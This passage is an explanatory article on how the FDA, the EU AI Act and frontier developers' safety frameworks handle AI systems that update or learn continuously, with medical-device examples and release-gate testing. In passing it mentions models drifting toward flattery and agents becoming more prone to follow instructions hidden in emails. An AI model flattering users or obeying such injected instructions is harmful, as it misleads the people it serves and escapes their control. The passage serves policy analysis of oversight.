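The previous version of the guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), includes an invented example of an intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient's heartbeat, blood pressure and other signals suggest the patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, and the plan limits how much sensitivity (the share of real emergencies the monitor detects) may fall.

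The FDA gives no numbers, but suppose the original monitor detects 90 percent of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of up to 3 percentage points. The manufacturer retrains the model and tests it as the protocol prescribes. If false alarms have fallen significantly and the results rule out a sensitivity below 87 percent, the manufacturer can release the update. It has to record the change, revise the labelling and tell users, but it doesn't need a new application.

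An improvement can fall outside the plan, just as a fault can. If the retrained model could also predict an emergency before it begins, the manufacturer would need a new application to advertise this ability, because the plan doesn't mention it or include a way to test it.

The monitor's limit applies to the difference from the original device, so a series of small losses can't add up to more than 3 points. Cursor hasn't said whether Composer's release gate has the same protection.

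### An actual update: Fibresolve

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a form of lung scarring from CT scans. Several of the researchers work for its manufacturer, IMVARIA. The first version used only the scan. The plan allowed IMVARIA to add a second model that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity.

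Both versions assessed the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version identified 37 of them and the old one 34. Among the 217 patients without the disease, the new version correctly classified 191 and the old one 188.

The plan allowed the new version's sensitivity to be at most 10 percentage points lower than the old version's. It was 3.6 points higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.2 points lower to 9.1 points higher. The update passed because even the bottom of that range was well within the limit. This is good evidence that the new version isn't much worse, but a difference of three patients is weak evidence that it is better.

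This was a single planned update, and Fibresolve doesn't learn from the patients it sees. A service that updated every few hours could use the same kind of test but would have to run it far more often. The FDA asks manufacturers that reuse test data to explain how they will avoid fitting the model to that data.

Repeated testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck. Fibresolve's test had about a 5 percent chance of passing a version exactly at the limit. If an operator ran such a test on 140 checkpoints a month, all exactly at the limit, about seven would pass.

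### Automatic updates

The FDA's guidance covers devices that update themselves, a process the agency calls continuous learning. A manufacturer must state whether software or people will install each change, how often updates will happen, and whether every device will receive the same updates. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates, but describes them as more complex. It suggests setting boundaries on what the software may change and discussing the plan with officials before applying.

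The guidance also lists questions for the manufacturer: whether users will see which version produced a result, whether they can refuse an update, how the manufacturer will notice if the device gets worse for one group of patients, and when it will return to an earlier version. Programmers raised some of the same concerns about Composer.

Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) studied AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 of the 794 devices, or 5.4 percent, had a plan. Dabek and colleagues call this a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices and say the barriers are still unknown.

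Predetermined change control plans are becoming more common in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 34 AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring, or how far conditions would have to change before the manufacturer retrained the model. The full plans may contain these details, but doctors and patients can't see them.

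There is little sign that any of these devices learns continuously. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers generally lock AI devices after authorization. The Congressional Research Service counts about 1,450 authorized AI devices and says none appears to use generative AI, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. The FDA's guidance applies to generative models, but officials said in the webinar that it has no specific advice for them.

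Afdideh and colleagues also built a prototype of the kind of release gate that a continuously learning device would need. It compares each retrained model with minimum scores and a fixed reference, and separately checks whether the version already in use is at risk. In one test, a model for predicting sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) had a sensitivity of 0.702, which was above the minimum of 0.66 but 0.021 below the reference. The gate allowed a drop of only 0.015, so it sent the model to human experts for review.

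In a later round with badly corrupted data, the gate rejected the new model and raised an alarm about the old one. The prototype can detect a change in the kind of patients a hospital treats, but not yet a change in how their symptoms relate to the disease. The researchers chose its thresholds only for illustration.

### The EU AI Act and systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Under Article 43(4), the provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification".

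Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning doesn't count as substantial if the provider predetermined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

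Suppose a company sells a system that ranks job applicants. It documents that it will retrain the system every month on new hiring data, and sets limits for accuracy and for differences in results between men and women. A monthly update within those limits needs no new assessment. If the company starts selling the system for deciding whom to dismiss, the purpose has changed and the exemption doesn't apply.

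*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act leaves open how precise such limits must be. A provider might specify a maximum error rate for each group of applicants, or just promise to maintain accuracy. The Act also requires less outside review than the FDA does. For most of the uses it lists as high-risk, including hiring, providers assess their own systems, so no regulator has to approve the limits beforehand.

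Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops that remain. If the hiring system gives low rankings to people from a certain school, few of them get jobs, and the next round of training has little evidence that they could have done well.

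A model that learns from users' approval has a similar loop, since its answers affect the ratings it later trains on. But the Act doesn't define "biased outputs", so it's unclear whether flattery would count, even in a high-risk system.

### Dates, and the agents outside the high-risk category

These rules do not apply yet. An amending law adopted in July 2026 delays the high-risk requirements for medical devices until August 2028, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026). For the uses that the Act itself lists, the requirements apply from December 2027. Providers therefore have no experience yet with the exemption for planned changes.

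The amending law also lets the European Commission limit the Act's requirements for medical devices where existing device law gives equal protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to set out the details. A separate proposal would add change control plans like the FDA's to EU device law, but lawmakers were still negotiating it when Freyer and colleagues wrote.

Most agents that learn from their users would not be high-risk. The high-risk category covers certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and listed sensitive uses, including hiring, grading students, assessing credit and policing. A coding assistant like Composer or a personal assistant like OpenClaw normally falls outside it, so its provider needs no conformity assessment and has no duty under Article 15(4).

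A system's risk category depends on what it is for, which is hard to determine for a general agent. If an employer uses a general assistant to screen job applicants, the employer can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. It would then be responsible for a model whose weights another company controls and might change several times a day.

### When developers must test a general model again

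The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful. Companies can use the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

Under the code, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a report explaining why a powerful model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reason to think something has seriously undermined this explanation. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it chooses, based on time or computing power, for example.

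A model that changes every five hours would go through about 876 checkpoints in six months. Under the code, the effects of small changes should be considered together, because the developer has to consider whether the explanation in its last report still holds. But the developer can tell only by testing, and the code sets no minimum frequency for the lighter tests.

The developers' own frameworks mostly rely on judgement too. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models and smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. OpenAI would have to measure a checkpoint to discover such a gain. The framework concentrates on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, so an update that only made a model more flattering would not trigger it.

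The September 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires another assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The original 2024 framework instead set a target of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

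Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning. Version 3, from February 2026, replaced this with risk reports every three to six months and an additional analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model.

Fixed dates help with a fast loop because they apply even if no single update is large enough to attract attention. However, a model updated every five hours would go through about 440 checkpoints in three months. None of these frameworks has a rule for how many small changes add up to a significant one, or for how many later checkpoints a test result covers. If a full assessment took two weeks, the loop would produce 67 more checkpoints before the results arrived.

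The developer could keep the tested checkpoint in service until the next one passed, but it would then release a new version only every two weeks. It could also argue that a checkpoint close to the tested one is probably just as safe, but relying on that would be risky. In one of the experiments on unauthorized instructions, attacks became far more successful within eight updates, which would take 40 hours at Composer's pace.

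### Whether anyone can write limits for a general agent

Advance approval works best when a system performs one task and its mistakes are easy to count. The manufacturer of a patient monitor can specify how many emergencies the device may miss and how many false alarms it may raise. If updates stay within those limits, patients get a better device sooner, and the regulator can concentrate on unplanned changes.

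Freyer and colleagues doubt that this can work for more open-ended systems. They support change control plans, but point out that a plan can include only changes the manufacturer can foresee, and that foreseeing them is often impossible for innovative AI. They also say that the flexibility of a US plan depends on what the regulator will accept. In their view, neither current EU law nor the proposed reform deals properly with agents or models that learn continuously.

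Their objection is stronger for a general agent, because its developer can't list all the tasks people will give it. For example, a limit on the number of failed coding tests would not catch an agent that has learned to follow instructions hidden in emails. The developer could add a limit for that, but only after someone had thought of the problem.

A developer can set some limits without predicting what the model will learn. Separate software can prevent an agent from deleting files or sending money without the user's permission, whichever checkpoint is running. An advance plan could allow frequent updates only while those controls stayed in place, and require a full assessment after a fixed number of releases. Such a plan would limit what a bad checkpoint could do, but wouldn't stop it from giving harmful advice.

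The Congressional Research Service mentions a more radical suggestion to regulate generative AI in medicine more like a health care provider than a device. Freyer and colleagues see some promise in regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a new system under a regulator's supervision. A sandbox could show how a continuously learning agent behaves with real users before anyone sets permanent limits for it. But each sandbox covers a single project for a limited period, so it can't replace a process for approving such agents for general use.
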